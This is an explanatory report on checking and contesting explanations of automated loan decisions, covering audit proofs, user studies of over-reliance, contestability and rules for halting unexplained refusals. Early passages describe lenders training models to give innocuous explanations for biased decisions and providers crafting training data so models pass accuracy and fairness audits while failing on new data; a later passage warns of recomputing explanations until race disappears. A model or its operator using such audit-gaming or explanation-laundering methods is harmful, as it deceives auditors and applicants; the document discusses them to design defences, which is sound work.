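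| The lender did not select a convenient random sample | The applicant's data are correct |

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocuous explanations, then commit to that model. They suggest adding a proof of how the lender trained it. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The proof shows that the model came from a declared training procedure and a committed dataset, without revealing the data or the model.

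But a lender could choose the training data dishonestly. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined cryptographic certificates of properties such as accuracy and fairness. A provider that knew the audit data in advance could design its training data so that an honestly trained model passed the audit. One such model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data from the same source. Six of the nine published schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable. The study did not cover explanations, but it would make sense to test them the way it recommends, on data the provider has not seen.

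If an auditor is allowed to see the model, a simpler check than a proof may be enough. The lender could give the auditor a copy before putting the model into use, and the auditor could rerun a random sample of decisions and explanations. Proofs are more useful when the lender will not show anyone the model, or when applicants want to check the calculation without relying on an auditor.

### An order for the checks

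The lender can run the system-wide checks before it makes any decisions and then test each explanation. It also needs a pass mark for each test, set in the halting rule.

| Order | Check | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the model version, explanation method, reference case, units and tests before any decisions | Picking a favourable explanation or test afterwards |
| 2 | Shuffle the repayment records, retrain and compare explanations | A method that ignores what the model learned |
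| 3 | Repeat the calculation with new random draws and slightly different inputs | Reasons that depend on chance |
| 4 | Replace the named factors with values from real applicants, and compare the result with randomly chosen factors | Reasons that had little effect on the score |
| 5 | Change sensitive attributes, such as sex or postcode, on genuine applications | Hidden influences, and models that behave differently on artificial inputs |
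| 6 | Have an auditor rerun a sample, or supply proofs | Explanations that the lender did not compute as declared |

The lender needs to do the second check only once for each model and method. The third and fourth apply to every notice and take little computation for a model with few factors. The fifth and sixth can use a sample of cases, although a sample may miss a manipulation that affects only a few people.

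Some bad explanations would pass all six. A model might discriminate through an attribute that nobody thought to change, or through a combination of ordinary inputs that acts as a proxy for one. Günther and colleagues proved that, for complex models, a notice can also be entirely faithful without giving the applicant any information about how the model would treat a slightly different application. And if the credit bureau had put someone else's late payment on the applicant's file, a notice naming the delinquency would accurately report what the model relied on. The mistake would be discovered only if the applicant understood the notice and checked the file.

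## Testing whether people can use the explanation

An explanation can pass every check in the previous section and still be useless to its reader. The loan applicant may not know what an "inquiry" is, or may be unable to see which inquiries the lender counted. A reviewer may read an accurate list of reasons and still confirm a mistaken refusal. The lender therefore has to test explanations on people as well as on the model, and the right test depends on what the reader needs to do.

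| Reader's task | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Predict the model | Show new applications and ask what the model would decide |
| Spot a wrong decision | Mix right and wrong decisions and ask which ones to accept |
| Find a data error | Plant one in the file, such as a wrong card limit |
| Choose an effective change | Run the model on the change the reader picks |
| Object on sound grounds | Have the reader write an objection to a decision with a known flaw |

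Many explanation methods have never undergone any of these tests. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing ways to generate counterfactual explanations evaluated them with users.

Other studies ask people how well they think they understood. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding for all seven kinds of chart tested and clearly raised perceived trust for six. These ratings don't measure whether readers understood correctly.

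### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Most experiments on decisions give participants advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. A useful explanation should make people follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often.

Early studies found that explanations often did only the first of these. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept both correct and incorrect advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice its large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

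Mishra and colleagues then ran their own trial, registering their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars and gave them advice that was correct 75% of the time. Half also saw written explanations.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Overall accuracy implied by these figures | 62% | 65% |

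The small fall in overriding could be chance. Accuracy rose because people followed the advice more often and the advice was usually right, not because they became better at recognising mistakes. Accepting all of the advice would have raised their accuracy further, to 75%. If the advice had been worse than their own judgement, the same increase in acceptance would have lowered their accuracy.

Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When the two agreed, people overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when the assessments were hidden. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. A loan reviewer could make the same mistake when SHAP and a counterfactual both identify card utilisation as important. Both describe the same model, and neither is evidence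 that the card data are right.

Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI labels. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutoring, tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong on 66% of the questions where the label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for participants recruited online. When the AI gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

### When a written explanation did help

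The best counterexample is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. Twenty people received each form of support.

| Support | Accuracy | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
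| AI answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both kinds of judgement. The people who received them were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

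The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles. In a study of 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation did not raise accuracy further (48.8%) but made people more confident. A second puzzle study, with 100 people, found no significant difference in accuracy between any forms of AI support.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of support depends on the task. This is plausible, because someone reading an explanation of a logic question can check each step against the question. But ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the logic questions and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the puzzles, so part of the difference may be due to a better explainer. If explanations help because people can check them, a loan reviewer who is told that utilisation was high should also see the card balance and limit.

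### The average effect across studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer et al., 2022) covered nine articles and found that explanations added a small, statistically insignificant benefit to AI advice. A later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 27 articles.

Haag found that AI advice with explanations improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means a random person given explanations would outperform a random person given only the advice about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

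Even this may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not significantly different from zero. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. The analysis covers only how accurately people classified cases, so a lender cannot use it to judge whether a notice helps applicants find errors in their files.

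### Whether people can predict the model

An applicant who understands the model should be able to guess how it would treat someone else. Röber and colleagues tested this with 236 people and a model that estimated house prices. One group got no explanations, and each of the others got feature importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each input instead of a single value.

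After a round of practice with the explanations, participants saw new houses without any AI output and guessed what the model would predict. No group given explanations did significantly better than the group given none. Explanations helped the language models that Mayne and colleagues used as predictors, so a lender cannot assume that explanations that pass such an automated test will also help people.

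Interval counterfactuals did help in other ways. People who had them estimated true prices more accurately when they could also see the model's prediction, and they later chose more often to let the model make the estimate. That choice was reasonable here because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. Greater reliance on the model would be a poor result for an explanation meant to expose the model's mistakes.

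### Why fewer appeals do not show a better explanation

A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported in November 2026 that explanations make people more willing to accept court rulings that go against them. According to ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 UK adults imagined losing a case in which the court had used AI. Some read how the AI worked, others how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

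On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 with an explanation. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they were told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they were told how it had reached its recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and higher trust.

These measures do not depend on whether the ruling was right. Respect has value in itself, and people who drop a hopeless appeal save time and money, but an explanation that discourages everyone equally also discourages people whose appeals should succeed. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 rulings, of which 100 are wrong.

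| | Appeals against the 900 right rulings | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Reassuring explanation | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Informative explanation | 90 | 80 | 170 |

Both explanations reduce appeals, but the reassuring one leaves 80 wrong rulings unchallenged and the informative one leaves 20. If more of the rulings were wrong, an informative explanation might increase the number of appeals. A court or lender that judged its notices by the number of complaints could easily choose the reassuring version, especially since Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that explanations with no useful content can also raise trust.

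### Changing an outcome and contesting it

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König distinguish two ways to get a refusal reversed. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was correct and changes their circumstances. An applicant who contests the refusal argues that it was wrong given their circumstances at the time.

The lender should approve an applicant when p(x) > τ, where x is the applicant's true inputs, p(x) is the proportion of people with those inputs who repay, and τ is the lender's threshold. In practice it approves when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate of p and x̃ is the inputs on file. A refusal can therefore be wrong because the model misestimates the repayment rate or because the file is inaccurate. It can also be wrong in a stronger sense if the applicant would have repaid, but nobody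 can observe that on the day of the refusal.

Under this framework, an applicant only has to persuade the lender that it misapplied its own threshold, not that the threshold is too strict.

### Why standard explanations rarely prove a decision wrong

People often suspect an error when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not turn a bad risk into a good one, so the model has apparently made a mistake, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal.

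Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. Its model estimates one applicant's chance at 40% when it is really 20%, and a nearly identical applicant's at 52% when it is really 26%. The refused applicant can show that the lender treats similar people differently, yet the refusal is correct because neither applicant's true chance is above 50%.

LIME and anchors have the same weakness. In LIME's explanation for the German applicant, asking for more money improved the chance of approval. If that direction is wrong, and LIME's linear approximation is close enough, some of the model's nearby estimates must be wrong. The nearby decisions could still all be right, because a wrong estimate can fall on the correct side of the threshold.

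An anchor might show that the model refuses everyone with a long loan and a poor current account, while an expert would approve anyone with good savings. The model must then be wrong about some people with all three, but the applicant may not be one of them.

These proofs assume that the common-sense rule is correct, which favors the explanations. They also set a high standard of proof, since a strange counterfactual can be a good reason to review a refusal without proving it wrong. The argument deliberately leaves out ethical objections. The Finnish man who learned that a lender would have approved him if he had been a woman could object to that without proving that he would have repaid.

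### Equally good models that disagree

The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement among models that came from the same data and selection process and differ only in details such as the random seed, so the lender had no reason to choose one over another.

Suppose 70 of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, the chance is at least the smaller group's share of the models.

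The 30% applies before anyone knows which model the lender has drawn, so it is not the chance that this refusal is wrong. The refusal may well be correct, and most of the other models give the same result. Because the models disagree, the outcome depended partly on luck, which is a stronger reason to have a person decide the case afresh than to approve the loan. Even when models agree on a refusal, it can be wrong, since models trained on the same flawed data can share a mistake.

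The applicant in the loan example would probably gain little from this evidence. If scores varied between models with a standard deviation of 1 point, almost no model would approve someone who averaged 3.5, while about 31% would approve someone who averaged 0.5.

The lender could also make the disagreement look smaller by comparing near-copies of its model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want it to sample the models at random, without regard to the individual's data. The sample also needs to be reasonably large, because if 5% of all suitable models would approve an applicant, a sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing none that would.

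### Wrong input values

An applicant who can prove the file is wrong has a stronger case. Suppose the loan applicant owes £1,800 on a card with a £6,000 limit, but the card company reported a limit of £2,000. The lender sees 90% utilisation when the true figure is 30%. Correcting the limit lowers the score from 3.5 to −0.5, so the lender's own model approves the loan.

The paper's proof assumes that the model judges the corrected inputs properly. A lender that disputed this would be questioning the model it had just used to refuse the applicant.

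People need to see the inputs on file to find such errors. Freiesleben and colleagues would also give them "what-if" access, which lets them try a limited number of other values and see the result. The applicant could learn that correcting the card limit is worth the effort, but disproving the late payment alone would leave the score at 0.5. Limiting the number of trials makes it harder to copy the model or look for ways to game it.

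### Overlooked facts

The remaining kind of evidence is a fact that was missing from the model's inputs. A student whom a program flags for cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. The loan applicant might show that a failure in their bank's systems caused the late payment. The model's output may have been correct given its inputs, but the lender should still reach a different decision once it knows more.

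Freiesleben and colleagues support this by proving that using additional facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions are the best possible for the facts available. The proof works for a threshold of 50%, as in the loan example, but the result can fail at other thresholds.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than a 10% risk of default. It has 1,000 applicants who look identical, and 7% of them would default, so it approves them all and makes 70 mistakes. It then learns a new fact that divides them into 500 people with a 2% risk and 500 with a 12% risk. It approves the first 500, of whom 10 default, and refuses the other 500, of whom 440 would have repaid, so it now makes 450 mistakes.

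Extra information still helps such a lender if its threshold reflects the cost of each kind of mistake. A 10% threshold makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. In units of the smaller cost, the extra information reduces the lender's losses from 630 to 530. But the benefit may go to the lender and not to applicants as a group.

Nobody has a perfect model for facts that were not in the data, so an officer has to judge how much a bank failure changes the risk. Applicants will submit only the facts that favour them, so the officer should verify new evidence and ask about anything the applicant has left out.

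### What a notice should contain besides the explanation

| Addition | What the loan applicant would get |
|---|---|
| Inputs on file, with their sources | The card balance and limit, the date of the late payment, and a list of the inquiries |
| Disagreement between models | How many of 100 equally good models would also have refused |
| What-if access | A few trials with corrected values |
| A way to add facts and request a review | Where to send evidence, by when, and who will decide |

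The explanation is still necessary because it shows the applicant which inputs to check first, but the review process matters just as much. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, argue that people need a way to contest a decision and a process for reviewing it, as well as an explanation. They describe a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against moderation decisions. Many had trouble because platforms often gave no instructions for appealing, and some platforms had no review process.

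These additions cost money. The lender has to train and check many models, answer evidence from applicants, and reveal something about how its model behaves. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it is doubtful whether an organisation should automate decisions if it cannot support people who want to contest them. Their framework also assumes that the lender wants to correct its mistakes. They leave open who should supply the evidence and settle the dispute when the lender does not want to correct them.

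They did not test their proposals on people, and a longer notice might overwhelm its readers. A lender could find out by giving volunteers mock refusals, some with a planted error, and comparing the new notice with the old one. It should count how many errors people find and how often they object to correct refusals. If 30% of readers found the error with the old notice, the lender would need about 93 people per notice reading refusals with an error to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 50%.

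## Deciding whether an accurate decision may stand without an explanation

Suppose the lender's model is accurate, but every explanation the lender computes for one refusal fails the checks. For some decisions the law determines what happens next, as the French and Italian rulings do for public authorities. Otherwise the lender must judge whether the refusal may stand.

A UK House of Lords committee, in *AI in the UK* (2018), called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. This might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks until someone found a way to explain them. The committee also wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if they were less accurate. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *To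 Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, the government replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the development of deep learning, and that transparency needed to be weighed carefully against the benefits of AI in healthcare.

The committee's rule applies to whole systems. It offers little help to a lender whose model can explain most refusals but not this one.

### The case for halting

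People who do not understand a decision struggle to correct or contest it. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. She argues that institutions owe this ability to people who are under their authority and cannot realistically avoid them.

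One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. She argues that most people with the same limited evidence would not have known that it gave them grounds to complain.

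Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to state their rules in general terms, give the reasons for them, and provide free experts to help people use this information. She does not ask them to explain how a model calculated each output. She describes an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to earn A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed explanation of their own case.

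That remedy is unavailable if nobody can state, even roughly, what rule a model follows. When the stakes are high and a system imposes harms or distributes entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out a procedure if people have no chance of understanding it well enough to adapt to it.

Critics doubt that this amounts to a general right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right. Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) argue that some decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go, and that requiring them to give true, independently checkable explanations would make their decisions worse. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right, although legality, fairness and trust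 can justify explanations in particular settings.

Their objection seems stronger for choosing a chief executive than for lending, where the lender knows what it is trying to predict and readable models predict it almost as well as opaque ones. Karlan and Kugelberg's point is harder to dismiss. The loan applicant could find a misreported card limit from the data on file alone. An explanation matters more when the file is long, or when the data are right but the model has used them badly.

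Having to give reasons may also make decision-makers more careful. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) cites the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, in which judges held that a minister had to consider people's representations himself rather than rely on a summary.

But people may ignore explanations if they are free to. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers, using an AI system's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that participants avoided explanations that might make them face discrimination and their own pursuit of profit. When arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, participants with different incentives avoided explanations almost equally often. A lender that wants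 explanations to restrain its loan officers should therefore require the officers to read them.

The remaining argument is that average accuracy does not justify a particular refusal. If 95% of a lender's 1,000 refusals are correct, the lender has wrongly refused 50 people, and the accuracy rate is no reason for any of them to accept the result.

Defenders of accuracy can compare automated decisions to criminal trials. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) describes a view he takes from the philosopher John Rawls, that a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. A verdict is then justified because the court followed the procedure, even if the verdict is wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who expects every decision to be right. However, a trial also lets the accused hear the evidence, reply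 to it and appeal, so the comparison does not justify the decisions of a lender that offers none of these.

### The case for letting accurate decisions stand

Doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin, for example, for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. In a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions, the philosopher Alex John London argues that where medicine lacks this kind of causal knowledge, preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can harm patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. If an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 serious cases and an explainable one finds 85, choosing the explainable one means missing five more of every 100 serious cases.

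The argument is strong for a diagnosis that doctors can later confirm, but weaker for a loan refusal. A patient and a doctor usually want the same outcome, and the patient can decline the treatment, but a loan applicant has not agreed to be refused. Researchers can test a drug by comparing patients who take it with patients who do not, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so any estimate of its accuracy on those people is partly guesswork. The loss of accuracy that worries London is also small in credit scoring, as the earlier comparison of models showed.

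Buijsman adds that an accurate model may not produce accurate decisions once people are involved. He cites a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In Dell'Acqua's 2022 study of 181 recruiters, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

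These results show that a lender should measure the accuracy of its final decisions, but not that explanations would improve that accuracy. Buijsman acknowledges that current explanation methods have mostly failed to improve it. He also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results overall, there is no reason to reject it based on its results.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes because the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract. For instance, a lender's outcomes can show that it refuses too many women, even if no one explains any single refusal, but not which of those women it should have approved.

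Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to requiring explainable AI but reaches a conclusion close to that of the requirement's supporters. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on the process behind it. An explanation is useful only if people already know which considerations are acceptable. If they do, they could write them into an ordinary program and would not need an opaque model. So an organisation should not give an opaque model a task that requires explanation.

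Recognising an acceptable reason is easier than knowing how much it should count, so the dilemma is less complete than it looks. A loan officer can tell that debt is relevant and religion is not, even if they can't write a formula for the risk of default. A model can learn from data how much each factor should count, and an explanation can still reveal that the model used religion.

### Whether the demand is a double standard

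Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), worry that regulators hold algorithms to a standard that people do not meet. Some witnesses made a similar point to the Lords committee, noting that human decisions can also seem illogical or impenetrable. If a bank may rely on an officer whose real motives nobody can inspect, it seems inconsistent to forbid a more accurate model because it is also opaque.

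People do sometimes invent their reasons afterwards, but Buijsman replies that even imperfect reasons give others a basis for deciding whether to agree. Scale also matters, because a biased officer affects only the applicants that officer sees, while a flawed model can repeat one mistake in every similar case. Vredenburgh thinks the standard for algorithms should be at least as strict as for people, partly because explanation methods make it easy to comply. This part of her argument is too optimistic, given the failures of those methods described in earlier sections.

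Some legal scholars would remove the double standard by holding machines to the standard that administrative law already sets for officials. As in Górski's comparison with judges, an authority would have to give a rationale but not disclose the model's weights. For example, if a Danish authority refuses to compensate a parent for earnings lost while caring for a sick child at home, it must state truthfully why the illness does not count as "serious, chronic or long-term" under the statute.

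To maintain this standard, an authority could have an official and a program each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official would choose the more convincing draft without knowing which one the program wrote, then finalise and sign it. This could work well if the senior official checks the case against the statute, but choosing the more convincing draft only tests plausibility. If the program reached its result because of the parent's nationality and then wrote a good argument about the illness, its draft could still be chosen. The proposal also suits benefits better than loans, because a statute sets out what the parent must prove, while the only rule that makes a score of 3.5 a refusal is the lender's own threshold.

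### Criteria for deciding

The arguments apply with different force to different decisions, and five considerations account for most of the variation.

| Consideration | Reason to let an unexplained decision stand | Reason to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | The loss is small, or money can make up for it | The person could lose a home, an income or a right |
| Effect on the person | It gives them what they asked for | It refuses, removes or punishes |
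| Independent check | People can confirm the ground without the model | Only the model's score supports it |
| Urgency | Waiting could cause serious harm | A few days make little difference |
| The alternative | A reviewer would be slower and no more accurate | A reviewer would decide better |

The usual starting point is how serious the decision's consequences are. Vredenburgh's right to explanation does not apply to low-stakes decisions, and for high-stakes ones she allows vaguer explanations of benefits than of harms and entitlements. Chris Reed, a law professor who gave evidence to the Lords committee, would accept some systems that nobody can explain in advance if society gains significantly and the losses can be compensated, but not if the systems put fundamental rights at risk.

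An organisation can divide decisions between software and employees according to their effect on the person. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose software pays any claim that scores high enough. Employees decide the rest without AI assistance and pay a sizable share of them. Every refused claimant can therefore get reasons from the person who refused the claim.

Pasquale gives a video of a car passing a red light as an example of a ground that people can check. The driver can watch the video and dispute it without knowing how the software recognised the car. The law forbids passing a red light and the video shows it happening, so the driver has a rationale for the decision, though not an explanation of the model. Pasquale also exempts simple, low-stakes matters, such as an online application for a fishing licence, if people can appeal to a human fairly soon and fairly nearby. He thinks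 such exceptions are relatively rare.

Urgency can justify acting before anyone has an explanation, but it rarely lasts. A bank that urgently blocks a payment tonight needs a separate reason to keep the account closed next month.

Evidence is needed to show whether a reviewer would decide better than the model. Suppose a model cannot explain 1,000 refusals, 100 of which are wrong, and officers review them all. If the officers correct 60 of the mistakes but wrongly approve 20 other applicants, the number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 60. If they correct 30 and wrongly approve 30, it stays at 100, and the only benefit of the wait is that applicants get a reason they can dispute. In that case, people who care only about outcomes would let the refusals stand. Vredenburgh could still object, because applicants who were wrongly refused would have no means of challenging the decision.

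### Four decisions

| Decision | What to do without an explanation | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | Hold it | Only the score supports it, and it can wait |
| Benefit payment | Pay, but hold any refusal, cut or debt notice | A lost income does harm quickly |
| Fraud block | Block briefly while a person investigates | The money could disappear within minutes |
| Emergency triage alert | Act on it | A clinician can examine the patient at once |

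Holding the loan refusal does the applicant little harm, because the alternative is an immediate refusal. The burden falls mostly on the lender, in officers' time. The main disagreement is over whether credit is an entitlement or an ordinary commercial benefit. Vredenburgh reads US law as treating it like an entitlement, since creditors owe reasons for every refusal, whereas discrimination law makes employers justify their hiring only when there is evidence of unfairness. Someone who sees a loan as a commercial benefit, available from many lenders with different models, could reasonably accept a general statement of the criteria. That view is less convincing where most lenders use the same score.

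An official can usually decide a benefits claim by applying the statute directly, so a reason should be available even when the model produces none. According to an Indiana state senator quoted by Vredenburgh, people received notices reading "failure to cooperate" after the state automated its welfare system. They no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which paper or signature was missing.

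Appeals may not correct such mistakes. Pasquale discusses a plan in Nevada to have generative AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits. Officials hoped it would cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee would review each draft, but experts warned that if a referee was careless, a court could not replace the referee's judgement with its own.

A fraud block is the least settled of the four. A bank may have good reason to say little, because a detailed explanation could show a fraudster what to avoid. But the block can also leave an innocent customer unable to pay rent. How long a block may last without an explanation depends on how much fraud it prevents and how many innocent customers it catches, and people can weigh those harms differently.

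The triage alert is the easiest case only if it adds care. Buijsman describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently. A flag from either was enough to send the woman for further tests, so the system could not cancel a test that the radiologist wanted. A model that moved a patient down the queue would need much stronger safeguards, because doctors might not see that patient until it was too late.

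In all these cases, favourable decisions go through more easily than unfavourable ones. Buijsman considers this fair because people who get what they asked for have nothing to contest. That is true when an insurer can pay every valid claim. But if an authority has 100 homes for 300 applicants, each unexplained approval is also part of the reason someone else was refused, and that person may want to know why the home went to another applicant.

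## Setting the rule that halts a decision

A halting rule has to be simple enough for a program to apply to every refusal. Let q(x) be a score for the quality of the explanation for applicant x, and let τ be the lowest score the lender will accept:

- If q(x) ≥ τ, release the refusal together with its explanation.
- If q(x) < τ, hold both.

The rule covers only refusals, because approvals can usually go ahead without an explanation.

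### Why low confidence is a poor trigger

Many systems already pass some cases to a person, which is called deferral or abstention. They usually do so when the model's confidence in its prediction is low or the case is unlike the training data, and neither test checks the explanation. In the loan example, the model predicts a 97% probability of default, so a rule based on confidence would release the refusal even if every explanation of it had failed. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* that a model can be both confident and correct while relying on the wrong inputs.

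Brom and Weigang tested whether confident decisions have more faithful explanations. They studied typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They ranked the words in each text by importance, deleted them in that order and measured how quickly the model's decision changed. In four tests, the correlation between the model's confidence and this measure ranged from −0.38 to 0.25, so even its direction varied.

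In one of their examples, the model was 99.7% sure of its answer, and a single word accounted for almost all of that probability. In another, it was 99.99% sure, but deleting any one word made no difference because the evidence was redundant. The word ranking explained the first decision well and the second hardly at all, although the model was slightly more confident about the second.

### Learning a quality score

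Stradiotti and colleagues propose a program called REX, which learns to recognise bad explanations from labelled examples. To build one, the lender would:

1. Compute SHAP values for several hundred past cases.
2. Measure the faithfulness and stability of each explanation.
3. Have experts label each explanation good or bad and, if they wish, mark inputs whose weights look wrong.
4. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the SHAP values and the two measurements.
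5. Choose the threshold τ.

The marks on individual inputs let REX create extra training examples by slightly altering weights that should not affect the label. This raised its scores by only about 2%, but the marks take little effort to collect.

The researchers tested REX on five datasets. In the table, the AUC shows how well each method ranks good explanations above bad ones.

| Prediction task | Share of bad explanations | AUC of REX | AUC of the best alternative |
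|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery | 33% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Asleep or awake | 60% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gender from celebrity photo attributes | 33% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| High income | 27% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Reoffending | 43% | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The alternatives included confidence in the prediction, how unusual the case was and how unusual the explanation was. On the sleep data, confidence had an AUC of 0.24, much worse than guessing, because more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

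A program, rather than a person, labelled the explanations in these five tests. It labelled an explanation good if the explanation was not among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, and if its weights mostly agreed with a list of inputs that should or should not matter. When a language model judged plausibility instead, REX's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.71 on the income data and from 0.99 to 0.70 on the reoffending data. REX still beat the alternatives, but its best results depended heavily on how the researchers produced the labels.

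Stradiotti and colleagues had 175 football fans rate 1,050 explanations from a model that estimates the chance of a shot becoming a goal. Each explanation received five ratings. The researchers then removed careless raters and the explanations that raters disagreed about most, which left 718. REX had an AUC of 0.64 on these, compared with 0.46 for prediction confidence. REX did better than guessing, but it would still score a bad explanation above a good one more than a third of the time. Including the disputed explanations would probably have made the task harder.

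The fans rated how closely each explanation matched the one they would have given, which measures plausibility. They could judge whether the goalkeeper's position ought to matter, but not whether the model had used it. A lender would need ratings from people who know credit and would have to measure faithfulness separately.

### When a faithful explanation reveals a bad model

Combining faithfulness and plausibility in one score can also penalize faithful explanations. In the reoffending test, an explanation failed if it gave any weight to sex or race, which were listed as inputs that should not matter. If the model did use race and the explanation accurately reported it, REX would learn to reject that explanation as low-quality, even though the fault was in the model.

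Holding the decision is still right, because nobody should be refused based on race. But if the lender treats the result as a failed explanation, it may recompute the explanation until race drops out of the list, then release the same refusal with a more acceptable reason. It would also keep using the same model to decide on applicants whose explanations happened not to show race.

The lender should therefore record why each explanation failed. An unfaithful or unstable explanation may need a better calculation. A faithful explanation that shows an unacceptable reason for the decision is evidence against the model, and the lender should send it to the people responsible for the model without recomputing it.

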